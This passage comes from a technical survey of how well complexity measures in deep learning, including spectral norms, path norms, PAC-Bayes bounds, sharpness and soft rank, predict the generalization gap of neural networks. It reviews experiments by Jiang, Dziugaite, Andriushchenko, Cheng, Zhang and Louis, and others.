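The other six coefficients average −0.36, so depth is not the only cause. More dropout and higher learning rates reduced the gap but increased the bound. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropout itself may partly cause the norms to grow. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, small batches similarly gave much larger norm bounds but slightly lower test error.

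Jiang and colleagues also tested other versions of the bound:

- Removing the constants and the explicit dependence on layer sizes did not change the coefficients.
- The product of spectral norms alone had a tau of −0.559, and dividing it by the margin gave −0.570.
- Measuring the weights from their initial values instead of from zero made the ranking worse, with a tau of −0.576 and a Psi of −0.508.

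The last result conflicts with theories in which networks that stay closer to their starting point generalize better. Distance from initialization was negatively correlated with the generalization gap even among networks trained without weight decay, so weight decay, which favours solutions near zero rather than near the initial weights, cannot be the full explanation.

The spectral bound was wrong so consistently that preferring the network with the *higher* bound would have ordered 77 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 74 percent for magnitude-aware sharpness. But no theorem supports this rule, and one would need test errors to discover it. It also fails in the experiments of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, where it would have favoured the networks trained on random labels.

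### Testing for a causal link

Psi can be used to detect measures that follow a single setting, but not to rule out those that follow several. Suppose we score each network by adding up the results of the seven rules of thumb, without looking at its weights. When only one setting varies, this score ranks the networks in the same order as the rule for that setting. Its Psi is therefore the average of the first row above, 0.59. This is higher than the Psi of any complexity measure in the study, even though the score does not cause networks to generalize.

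Jiang and colleagues call Psi only a small step towards finding causes, and they add a second test. It asks whether a measure still provides information about the gap when some of the settings are known. For a pair of networks a and b, let V_μ be the sign of μ(a) − μ(b) and V_g the sign of g(a) − g(b). The *conditional mutual information* given a set S of settings is

I(V_μ; V_g | S) = Σ p(s) Σ p(v_μ, v_g | s) · ln[ p(v_μ, v_g | s) / (p(v_μ | s) · p(v_g | s)) ]

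The outer sum runs over the values s of the settings in S, and the inner sum over the four combinations of signs. The result is zero if knowing the order of the measure's values doesn't help predict the order of the gaps once S is known. Jiang and colleagues divide the result by the uncertainty about V_g that remains when S is known, so that 1 means perfect prediction. They calculate this ratio for every set S of at most two settings and take the lowest value as the measure's score.

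The method comes from an algorithm for inferring causal diagrams. The algorithm keeps a link between two quantities unless they are independent given some set of other variables. The table shows the lowest information among sets of each size.

| Measure | No setting known | One setting known | Two settings known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Path norm | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
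| Spectral bound, from zero | 0.219 | 0.067 | 0.036 |
| Spectral bound, from initialization | 0.254 | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.174 | 0.115 | 0.054 |
| Noisy oracle, 5 points | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.050 |

The parameter count must score zero because depth and width determine it. The spectral bound from zero has a score of 0.219 for information about the generalization gap, but only 0.081 once depth is known, so most of that information comes from depth.

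The causal test uses mutual information, which ignores direction, so a reversed ranking scores as well as a correct one. Jiang and colleagues write that magnitude-aware sharpness, the measure with the best ranking, has the highest score overall. But in their full results, the spectral bound measured from initialization scores slightly higher, at 0.0559 against 0.0544, even though it ranks networks strongly in reverse.

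A low score is evidence against a direct link, because one or two settings then account for the association. A high score is much weaker evidence for one. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, point out that if more than two settings affect both the measure and the gap, the others can still produce a correlation when two are fixed. The score built from seven rules of thumb would benefit from this. Fixing all seven settings does not solve the problem, because the calculation then gives zero for every measure, including one that does influence generalization.

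The test also assumes that the training settings affect generalization only through some complexity measure. Even if this is true, a measure that only resembles the real cause could still score high. Telling the two apart would require changing the measure while holding the training settings fixed, which Jiang and colleagues did not do.

### How far the rankings extend

The main results varied little between training runs. Over the five runs on CIFAR-10, magnitude-aware sharpness averaged a Psi of 0.512, with a standard deviation of 0.006. On SVHN its Psi was 0.517, and the spectral bound again ranked networks in reverse, with a Psi of −0.329.

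The loss at which training stopped made a larger difference. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training CIFAR-10 networks at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the path norm had the highest tau and Psi of all the measures. Its Psi was 0.345, compared with 0.256 for magnitude-aware sharpness. The advantage of sharpness therefore depends on how closely the networks fit their training data.

Both data sets consist of small pictures in ten categories, and all the networks belong to one family of convolutional networks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are small compared with those used in practice, and that varying more than seven settings would test causes better. They also excluded data augmentation, a normal part of training image classifiers, to keep the comparison fair. Zhang and Louis add that minor changes, such as using a different variant of stochastic gradient descent,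 can change whether the path norm rises or falls as the training set grows.

Psi separates the settings but is still an average. A coefficient of 0.33 for depth could mean that the measure gets one of the three pairs wrong in every group, or that it ranks two-thirds of the groups perfectly and the rest in reverse order. In the second case, the measure would be reliable under some training conditions and misleading under others, and the average would not show which. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore judge measures by their worst failures.

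## Sharpness as a complexity measure

Magnitude-aware sharpness had the highest Psi in the 2019 comparison of forty measures. A network is at a *flat minimum* if small changes to its weights hardly raise the training loss, and at a *sharp minimum* if they raise it a lot. Many researchers expect networks at flat minima to generalize better. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual intuition that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only a little where it is flat.

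### Average case, worst case and curvature

Let L(w) be the training loss of a network with weights w. *Average-case sharpness* is the average rise in loss when we add random noise u to the weights:

S_avg = E_u[ L(w + u) ] − L(w)

Each entry of u is an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. *Worst-case sharpness* is the largest rise that any change of length at most ρ can cause:

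S_max = max over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + u) − L(w)

*Hessian-based* measures use the curvature of the loss. The Hessian H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and each eigenvalue λᵢ of H is the curvature in one of a set of perpendicular directions. At a minimum, for small σ and ρ,

S_avg ≈ (σ²/2) · tr(H) and S_max ≈ (ρ²/2) · λ_max

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues and λ_max is the largest of them. These two measures can disagree. Suppose network A has a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in the others, while network B has a curvature of 1 in 1,000 directions. By the largest eigenvalue, A is 100 times as sharp as B. By the trace, B is ten times as sharp as A.

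The approximation for S_max fails when training stops before reaching a minimum. The slope of the loss then outweighs the curvature, so worst-case sharpness mostly measures how far training was from reaching a minimum. The slope cancels out in average-case sharpness because noise in opposite directions is equally likely.

### Why flatness might help

The PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise on the weights contains average-case sharpness, as Cheng and colleagues show. The average training loss of the noisy networks is L(w) + S_avg. With the prior centred on zero instead of the initial weights, and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

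E_u[test loss at w + u] ≤ L(w) + S_avg + √( (‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

The second term on the right measures sharpness, and the third mostly measures the size of the weights. Raising the noise level σ increases the second term and decreases the third. For example, with 50,000 training examples, weights of norm 20 and a Hessian with trace 4, the two terms add up to 0.47 for σ = 0.1, 0.30 for σ = 0.2 and 0.43 for σ = 0.4. The best σ is smaller for a sharper network, which makes the norm term larger. The bound therefore supports flatness only in combination with a small norm.

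The same argument works in terms of description length. If a weight between −1 and 1 can be off by 0.001 without harm, we need to distinguish 1,000 values, which takes about 10 bits. If it can be off by 0.1, we need only ten values, which takes 3.3 bits. A network whose weights can all be off by that much at once has a shorter description, and therefore a better compression bound. But even at 3.3 bits per weight, a network with a million weights needs 3.3 million bits. To guarantee a generalization gap of at most 25 percentage points with 50,000 examples, the description can be no longer than about 9,000 bits. Flatness in this sense might explain why one network generalizes better than another, but it does not by itself make the bound small.

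### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, object that one can change the sharpness of a ReLU network at will without changing its function. A network with two weights, a and b, is enough to see this. It computes b · ReLU(a·x), and its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. For positive a, the squared error is

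L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²

Every pair of positive weights with ab = 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs compute the same function. At such a minimum, the Hessian has diagonal entries 2b² and 2a² and off-diagonal entries 2. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 2(a² + b²), and the latter is also the trace.

| Weights a and b | Largest eigenvalue and trace | Loss after lowering b by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 0.01 |
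| 10 and 0.1 | 200.02 | 1 |

The second network is 50 times as sharp as the first, although the two make identical predictions on every input. Lowering b by 0.1 barely affects the first network but sets b to zero in the second, which then outputs zero for every input.

Dinh and colleagues prove the same for larger ReLU networks, where any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large trace and largest eigenvalue. In deep networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large together, so ignoring a few extreme directions does not help. Worst-case sharpness has the same defect, because one can shrink a layer's weights until a permitted perturbation can set them all to zero. An older definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. This volume is infinite for every minimum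 of a ReLU network, so all minima count as equally flat.

The PAC-Bayes argument does not answer this objection to flatness. The divergence between two distributions stays the same if we rewrite both in new parameters, but flatness changes, because noise of equal size on every weight becomes noise of unequal size after rescaling.

However, training does not necessarily find these very sharp equivalents. In the two-weight example, the sharpness 2(a² + b²) can grow without limit, but its minimum is 4, reached when the weights are equal. Weight decay favours equal weights, so networks trained with it may be similar enough in scale for their sharpness to be comparable. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge earlier experiments in which the minima that generalized well tended to be flatter. Their result shows that sharpness cannot explain generalization independently of how the weights are parameterized,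 but it does not rule out a correlation between the two among networks trained in similar ways.

### Adaptive sharpness

*Adaptive sharpness* changes each weight in proportion to its size. In the two-weight network, a becomes a(1 + s) and b becomes b(1 + t), where s and t are the relative changes. The output is then ab(1 + s)(1 + t), and since ab = 1, the loss no longer depends on how the product is divided between a and b. Hessian-based versions multiply each entry Hᵢⱼ by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the example, this makes every entry 2 and the trace 4 at every minimum.

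This definition works for any rescaling that multiplies weights by constants without changing the network's function. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that it covers the main rescalings in residual networks and very nearly covers those in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They credit the definition to Kwon and colleagues (2021) and note that an earlier magnitude-aware version reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

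Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's scores. For a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss and one training example with a margin of 5, shrinking all the weights by 10 percent raises the loss by 0.0043. If we first multiply the weights by ten, the margin becomes 50 and the same relative change raises the loss by about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Both classifiers make the same predictions, but the second looks almost perfectly flat. One remedy is to divide the scores for each example by their standard deviation across the classes before measuring sharpness.

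A harder problem is that the right definition of sharpness depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model whose coefficients βᵢ are products of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. With a suitable scaling of the noise and simplified data, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. A model with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), at 1 against 1.6, but sharper in the worst case, at 1 against 0.4. The average-case measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better when all of them matter about equally. In an experiment with 200 such models and mostly irrelevant inputs, even the average-case measure had a Kendall's tau of only about 0.8.

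For photographs and deep networks, nobody knows which definition plays this role.

### Flat networks that generalize worse

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger networks than the 2019 study used. They compared only networks with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples, which should make the networks easier to rank. None of their experiments supported the strong hypothesis that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, or the weaker one that the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too.

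The first group consisted of 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 percent. With normalized scores, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero. Without normalization it was negative, so the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on a much larger collection of images. Most of these versions had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not identify the versions with the lowest ImageNet error. On test sets of unusual pictures, such as sketches, flatter networks did consistently worse. The bounds do not cover these test sets, because they do not follow the training distribution, but the result contradicts a common belief that flatness makes networks robust.

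A third experiment used 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed. On one set of tricky sentences, their error rates ranged from 45 to 95 percent, but no correlation between sharpness and error exceeded 0.04.

The ImageNet networks may not have fitted their training data, and the main comparisons use test error instead of the generalization gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1 percent training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, however, tau was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

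The learning rate explains part of this pattern. Higher learning rates produced flatter networks for both architectures. A high learning rate often improves generalization when a network starts from random weights, but in fine-tuning it can destroy useful features the model has learned. Flatness can therefore look beneficial in the first case and harmful in the second. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and weight decay influence generalization largely through the same randomness in training as the learning rate. Three of the seven settings in the 2019 comparison belong to this group, so the comparison may have counted sharpness's relationship to one underlying cause three times. It also left out data augmentation, where sharpness failed for the ResNets.

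Simpler cases confirm that flatness is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports artificial tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks and proves that flatness implies generalization in some settings. In other settings, some of the flattest models do not generalize, and neither do the models found by training methods that seek flat minima. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest models again do not generalize, but these methods still find models that do. The practical success of these methods is therefore weak evidence that flatness causes generalization.

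### Counting the curved directions

In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) argue that flatness matters but that the trace and the largest eigenvalue measure it badly. They propose the *soft rank* of the Hessian, Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + γ), where γ is the strength of weight decay. Guyon and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the capacity of their digit classifiers. With γ = 0.01, directions with curvatures of 5,000 and 1 each add about 1 to the soft rank, whereas the first adds 5,000 times as much as the second to the trace.

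Soft rank also largely avoids the rescaling objection. In the two-weight network with γ = 0.01, soft rank is 0.998 when the weights are 1 and 1, and 0.99995 when they are 10 and 0.1. As γ approaches zero, soft rank approaches the ordinary rank of the Hessian, which is the number of directions with any curvature. Rescaling cannot change that number. Shoham and colleagues point out that rescaling changes the weight decay penalty, so a rescaled network is usually no longer a minimum of the full training objective.

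The measure has a theoretical basis in classical statistics. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so predictions it gives a probability of 80 percent are right about 80 percent of the time. If a calibrated model has weak weight decay and its errors are unrelated to how its outputs respond to the weights, the expected gap in loss approaches the soft rank divided by the number of examples, n, as n grows. With a soft rank of 500 and 50,000 examples, the gap would be about 0.01.

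For other models, one must multiply this estimate by the ratio of the model's squared error to its uncertainty. If a network has overfitted, one cannot estimate this ratio from the training data, because it approaches zero on the training examples but grows on new data if the network makes highly confident mistakes. The theory is therefore least reliable for networks that fit their training labels perfectly, and the classical bounds are also loose for these networks.

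Shoham and colleagues tested soft rank on three small architectures, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN images reduced to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels. They varied the training set size, learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They approximated the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix.

| Measure | Kendall's tau with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Logarithm of a determinant, from Bayesian statistics | 0.82 |
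| Soft rank, diagonal of the matrix only | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

These correlations are high, but soft rank had an advantage in this test. The strength of weight decay, γ, varied by a factor of ten million, and it appears in the formula for soft rank but not in the trace or the largest eigenvalue. Comparing soft rank with a ranking by γ alone would show how much the curvature adds. The networks were also far from the usual overparameterized setting. The one with a single hidden layer had about 4,200 parameters, fewer than the 5,000 examples in the smallest training set.

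### Combining sharpness with a second measure

The PAC-Bayes bound has a sharpness term and a norm term, and Cheng and colleagues ask whether the two together explain what neither explains alone. They form sixteen pairs from four sharpness measures and four complexity measures. The sharpness measures, all adaptive, are the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and a version of each that uses large changes to the weights. For the large-change version of the trace, they add noise to each weight with a standard deviation of half the weight's size, average the rise in loss, and divide by the squared noise level.

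The complexity measures are the norm of the weights, the path norm, the product of spectral norms and a *function norm*. To compute the function norm, one runs the network on a fixed set of images, subtracts the average score from the scores for each image, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The function norm depends only on the network's outputs, so changing the weights in a way that preserves those outputs does not affect it.

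The Pareto contradiction rate counts only pairs of networks in which one is lower on both measures. An invented example shows how it works:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Network 1 is lower than networks 2 and 4 on both measures, and networks 2 and 3 are each lower than network 4 on both. These comparisons give four predictions, of which only the one for networks 2 and 4 is wrong, so the error rate is 25 percent. Network 3 is sharper than networks 1 and 2 but less complex, so the method makes no prediction for those two pairs.

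Cheng and colleagues kept between 24 and 58 networks that had fitted their training data for each combination of data set, architecture and optimizer. The size of the change to the weights mattered far more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. They paired sharpness with the norm of the weights for a version of VGG13, an image network, that lacked batch normalization (a step that standardizes the signals inside a network). The contradiction rate was 61.0 percent with the trace and 59.0 percent with the largest eigenvalue, but these rates fell to 3.0 and 5.6 percent when the changes to the weights were large.

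The function norm was the most reliable complexity measure, especially across pooled networks of different kinds. Across four architectures, pairing it with the large-scale trace gave a rate of 2.1 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the norm of the weights.

Part of this advantage may come from Cheng and colleagues measuring the gap as test loss minus training loss. If we multiply all the scores of a network with no training errors by ten, its function norm grows tenfold, its training loss falls towards zero, and its loss on misclassified test images rises about tenfold. The gap in loss grows, but the test error stays the same. The function norm could therefore partly predict how confident a network's mistakes are instead of how many it makes. Small-scale sharpness falls when the scores grow, which may be why the trace alone often ordered these gaps worse than chance. Sharpness measured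 with noise large enough to cause mistakes on the training images would not have this weakness.

The approach failed for WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 without batch normalization, where the best of the sixteen pairs still had a contradiction rate of 27.7 percent. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would help or whether a third factor is missing.

### Better rankings or fewer comparisons

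The number of pairs that the contradiction rate leaves out follows from the error rates of the two measures on their own, which Cheng and colleagues also report. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of all pairs that each measure puts in the wrong order, r the contradiction rate, and p the share of pairs on which the measures agree. If there are no ties, both measures are wrong on a share rp of the pairs, and exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree. So e₁ + e₂ = 2rp + (1 − p), which gives

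p = (1 − e₁ − e₂) / (1 − 2r)

The table applies this to pairs that include the function norm. All numbers are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Networks and sharpness measure | Sharpness alone, wrong | Function norm alone, wrong | Contradiction rate | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Hessian trace | 55.4 | 25.7 | 1.2 | 19 |
| ResNet18, large-scale trace | 13.3 | 25.7 | 1.5 | 63 |
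| VGG13, large-scale trace | 21.2 | 24.1 | 2.8 | 58 |
| Four architectures, large-scale trace | 36.1 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 54 |
| WideResNet without batch normalization, large-scale trace | 46.3 | 29.1 | 31.3 | 66 |

The best error rate, 1.2 percent, covers only about a fifth of the pairs. The large-scale trace covers a much larger share but still leaves more than a third of the ResNet18 pairs unranked. Using either measure to rank the remaining pairs would reproduce that measure's own ranking, with its original error rate. Skipping pairs on which a single measure's values are close could also lower its error rate. On the same ResNet18 networks, the path norm alone ranked all the pairs and got 8.3 percent wrong.

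Linear regression is a fairer test of whether two measures predict the gap better than one, because it gives a prediction for every network. For VGG13, the large-scale trace alone accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the gap and the function norm for 30 percent. Together they accounted for 97 percent, compared with 83 percent for the path norm, the best single measure, so the two complement each other within this architecture. But setting the regression's weights requires networks with known gaps, and the benefit shrinks when the networks are more varied. Across the four pooled architectures, the function norm alone accounted for 81 percent of the variation, and adding sharpness raised this to 88 percent.

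## Whether the rankings hold under other training settings and in language models

Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory of generalization should be judged by its worst prediction within its intended range of settings. Psi averages failures, so they repeated the 2019 comparison of forty measures with a criterion based on each measure's worst failure.

### Worst cases instead of averages

They trained Network-in-Network models on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with five depths, five widths, five learning rates and four training set sizes, for a total of 1,000 combinations across the two datasets. For each combination, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. As in the 2019 study, training stopped at a loss of 0.01, and all but 300 of the 10,000 networks reached that loss.

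In their terminology, an *environment* is a pair of combinations of settings that differ in only one setting, such as two blocks of layers against three. With ten networks for each combination, there are 100 pairs of networks to compare. The *sign-error* of a measure is the share of these pairs that it puts in the wrong order, and its *robust sign-error* is its highest sign-error in any environment. A measure that is always right in 99 environments and always wrong in one has an average sign-error of 1 percent but a robust sign-error of 100 percent.

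A test set of 10,000 images may put two networks with nearly equal test errors in the wrong order by chance. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore keep a pair only if Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with a probability above 50 percent, that the measured order is the true one. For 10,000 images, this removes pairs whose errors differ by less than about 2 percentage points. They give more weight to remaining pairs with larger differences, and they drop environments with too few usable pairs, which leaves only 328 of the 4,000 environments in which the width changes. The 2019 comparison had no such filter, so some of the ranking errors it found, especially for width, were probably noise.

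All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 100 percent, meaning that for each measure, there is at least one change of settings whose effect it predicts in the wrong direction for every pair of networks. The criterion is strict, since one such change among thousands is enough for a measure to fail. But a validation set of 10,000 images would do far better, because it rarely misorders two networks whose errors differ by 2 points or more.

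The results for individual settings are more informative. Most measures correctly fell when the training set grew. Dziugaite and colleagues had divided every measure by √n, but a norm can grow faster than √n, in which case the measure still rises. Products of Frobenius norms rose with more data in some environments, mostly for shallow and narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found similar growth on MNIST through experiments designed to look for it, whereas the worst-case criterion revealed it automatically.

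Depth produced the clearest conflict with the 2019 results, in which several measures ranked networks of different depths very well. In the new experiments, no measure ordered CIFAR-10 networks of different depths much better than a coin flip, even on average. One of the better measures, a version of magnitude-aware sharpness that uses random noise instead of the worst-case change, did well when depth rose from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures came from CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the path norm ordered networks of different depths correctly in every environment. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout and none of the new ones did, so the two studies may disagree partly because they sampled different networks.

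The results for the learning rate also differed. In the later study, norm-based measures tracked its effect better than other measures did, whereas in 2019 the path norm was almost unrelated to its effect and the spectral bound ranked networks in reverse. In both studies, though, the path norm and the measures based on noise in the weights did well on average, and spectral norms did badly.

Many failures occur only in a small part of the grid. On SVHN, a PAC-Bayes measure made errors about depth in only ten environments, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and 6,250 training images. Dziugaite and colleagues also tried a milder criterion, under which a measure only has to predict the effect of a change, such as going from two blocks to three, on average over the other settings. The worst sign-error of magnitude-aware sharpness then fell well below 100 percent.

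They also used each measure to predict the size of the gap, fitting one straight line across all 1,000 combinations of settings to minimize the worst error. Many measures did better than a constant prediction, and the path norm was again among the best. The measures therefore contain information about generalization, but fitting the line required networks with known test errors.

A measure can be useful within a limited range of settings even if it does not cause good generalization. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with support vector machines. Doubling all the weights of a trained linear classifier doubles its norm but changes no prediction, so the norm cannot be a cause of the test error. But a support vector machine uses the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, so its norm reflects how far apart the two classes lie, which matters for generalization.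 This connection holds as long as nobody changes the weights after training. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore test measures only on a chosen family of settings and do not require them to hold under every possible intervention.

### A competition to predict the gap

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to find measures that work on unfamiliar networks. Contestants submitted a program that takes a trained network and its training data and returns one number, which should be larger for networks with larger gaps. The program ran on the organizers' computers and could not access the test images or a record of the optimizer.

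Contestants could develop their programs on two public collections of networks and try them on two hidden ones. The final ranking used four more collections, whose networks were trained on small pictures of flowers, pets, clothing and the CIFAR-10 categories. All the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but two with the same architecture could differ by up to 20 points in test accuracy. Because the final data sets and architectures varied, a measure tuned to one kind of network was unlikely to win.

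The organizers scored entries by calculating the conditional mutual information from the 2019 study separately for each collection and averaging the results. This score does not depend on the direction of the ranking, so a measure that ranked the flower networks correctly and the clothing networks in reverse would do as well as one that ranked both correctly. However, nobody could use the first measure on a new data set without first checking its direction there.

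The organizers supplied the VC dimension as a weak baseline and the true generalization gap with added noise as a strong one, which they expected few entries to beat. Entries did not need a theoretical basis. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020) describes an entry that used the networks' internal representations of the images.

Mežnar and Škrlj (2020), in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*, describe the entry that finished eighth. They defined seven simple scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of training images that the network classifies by a clear margin. Each score could be added, inverted or left out, and they tested all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on the public networks. They kept the best one, which used the share of weights that had moved unusually far from their starting values and two scores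 for how much accuracy varied when the network was briefly retrained at different learning rates.

This search provides little evidence about why networks generalize. The two public collections contain at most 150 networks, so some of the 2,187 combinations could rank them well by luck. Combinations that share most of their scores will rank networks similarly, so if one does well by luck, the others probably will too. The resemblance among the best combinations, which gave Mežnar and Škrlj confidence, is therefore weak evidence against luck.

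Kuhn and colleagues took a more theoretical route to a new measure. They derived a PAC-Bayes bound for networks with weights removed at random, as long as the training error does not rise too much. If k is the fraction of weights that remain, the complexity term in the bound is k‖w‖²/2. They acknowledge that the bound is vacuous for many large networks. Their measure, *prunability*, uses k without the norm. To compute it, they remove the smallest weights instead of random ones until the training loss has risen by 10 percent.

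They report that prunability predicts generalization well across many convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and that it follows double descent better than earlier measures. However, the theorem no longer covers the measure after these two changes. Similarly, magnitude-aware sharpness performed best in 2019 without the norm that its bound requires.

### Measures that change while the test error stays the same

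The comparisons so far ask whether a measure differs between networks with different test errors. Zhang and Louis ask the reverse question, whether a measure stays about the same when the test error does. They trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 pictures from FashionMNIST, the collection of clothing images, and changed only the optimizer or the learning rate. The test error barely changed, but the path norm did:

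| Optimizer and learning rate | Size of the path norm | Trend as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | starts at about 10⁵ | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 10⁻¹ | changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts at 10⁵ to 10⁶ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

Here, a tenfold change in learning rate, which is well within the range that practitioners try, changed the path norm about a millionfold.

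Zhang and Louis suggest that different training methods find different solutions among the many that fit the data. In linear regression with more features than examples, this difference alone can change how a norm of the weights depends on the training set. If the method finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, the sum of absolute weights keeps changing steadily as data are added. If it minimizes the sum of absolute weights, each raised to the power 1.2, the sum of absolute weights levels off.

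The learning rate also affected whether the path norm rose or fell as the share of random labels increased. With SGD, it fell at a learning rate of 0.001 and rose at 0.1. In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues had cited higher norms under random labels as evidence in favour of norm measures, but this evidence evidently depends on how the networks are trained.

Some measures also keep changing after the network fits its training data. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly after about 114 passes through the data. The path norm kept growing after that, while the test error stayed on a similar scale. With SGD, the network fitted the data after about 27 passes, and the path norm then slowly fell. The norm of the weights and their distance from initialization also kept growing under Adam but stayed nearly constant under SGD.

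A likely reason is that the scores keep growing under cross-entropy. Dividing by the margin removed such growth in Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's experiments, but under Adam the path norm kept rising even after it was divided by the margin.

### A PAC-Bayes measure that cannot tell MNIST from CIFAR-10

Besides the path norm, Zhang and Louis examined the PAC-Bayes measure that barely distinguishes MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Its formula is

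√( (‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n )

Here σ is the largest amount of random noise that can be added to the weights before the training error exceeds a fixed level. This measure depends less on the training settings than the path norm does. But its values for the three data sets stayed close together at every training set size, while the test errors fell at different rates. The most predictable change in the measure comes from dividing by √n, which is the same for all data sets.

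The measure also responded weakly to random labels. With 10,000 training images and a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 under Adam as the labels became noisier, and stayed between about 12 and 13 under SGD. Switching the optimizer changed the measure far more than corrupting the labels did.

### Changing the scale of the weights through the learning rate

Many modern networks contain normalization layers, which make the network's output independent of the overall size of the weights that precede those layers. Zhang and Louis use this to construct two training runs that produce identical predictions at every step but very different weights.

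If multiplying all the weights by c leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient at the larger weights is 1/c times the original gradient. An update must be c times as large to have the same effect on the larger weights, so the learning rate must be c² times as high. A run whose learning rate grows exponentially can therefore match a run with a fixed learning rate, provided the weight decay is adjusted. After t steps, its weights are α⁻ᵗ times as large as those in the fixed-rate run, for a suitable α slightly below 1.

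For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, the theorem allows α = 0.9995. After 10,000 steps, the network makes the same predictions as the one from the ordinary run, but its weights are about 150 times as large and the learning rate is about 22,000 times its starting value.

Zhang and Louis trained a normalized network on MNIST with a learning rate that grew faster and faster. The PAC-Bayes measures and the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10 percent.

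This is the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues raised against sharpness, except that here a training procedure produces the altered weights, while they altered them by hand. Dziugaite and colleagues partly fix the problem by combining each batch normalization layer with the weights before it and computing the measures from the result. Multiplying the original weights by c then has no effect, because the normalization divides by a number that is also c times as large.

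### Scoring instability

To compare measures, Zhang and Louis trained networks of three architectures on two data sets with various learning rates, optimizers, stopping rules and random seeds. They then looked at pairs of networks with the same architecture and data whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. Their score for a measure is the typical difference between the logarithms of its values for the two networks in a pair. The table gives this difference as a ratio, so 2 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of 2 between networks that generalize about equally well.

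| Measure | Typical ratio at equal test error |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1 |
| Inverse of the margin | 1.2 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness, with random noise | 1.3 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 1.7 |
| Product of spectral norms, root taken over the layers | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialization | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

Zhang and Louis acknowledge that stability alone does not make a measure good. The parameter count is perfectly stable because it does not depend on training, but it ranks networks badly.

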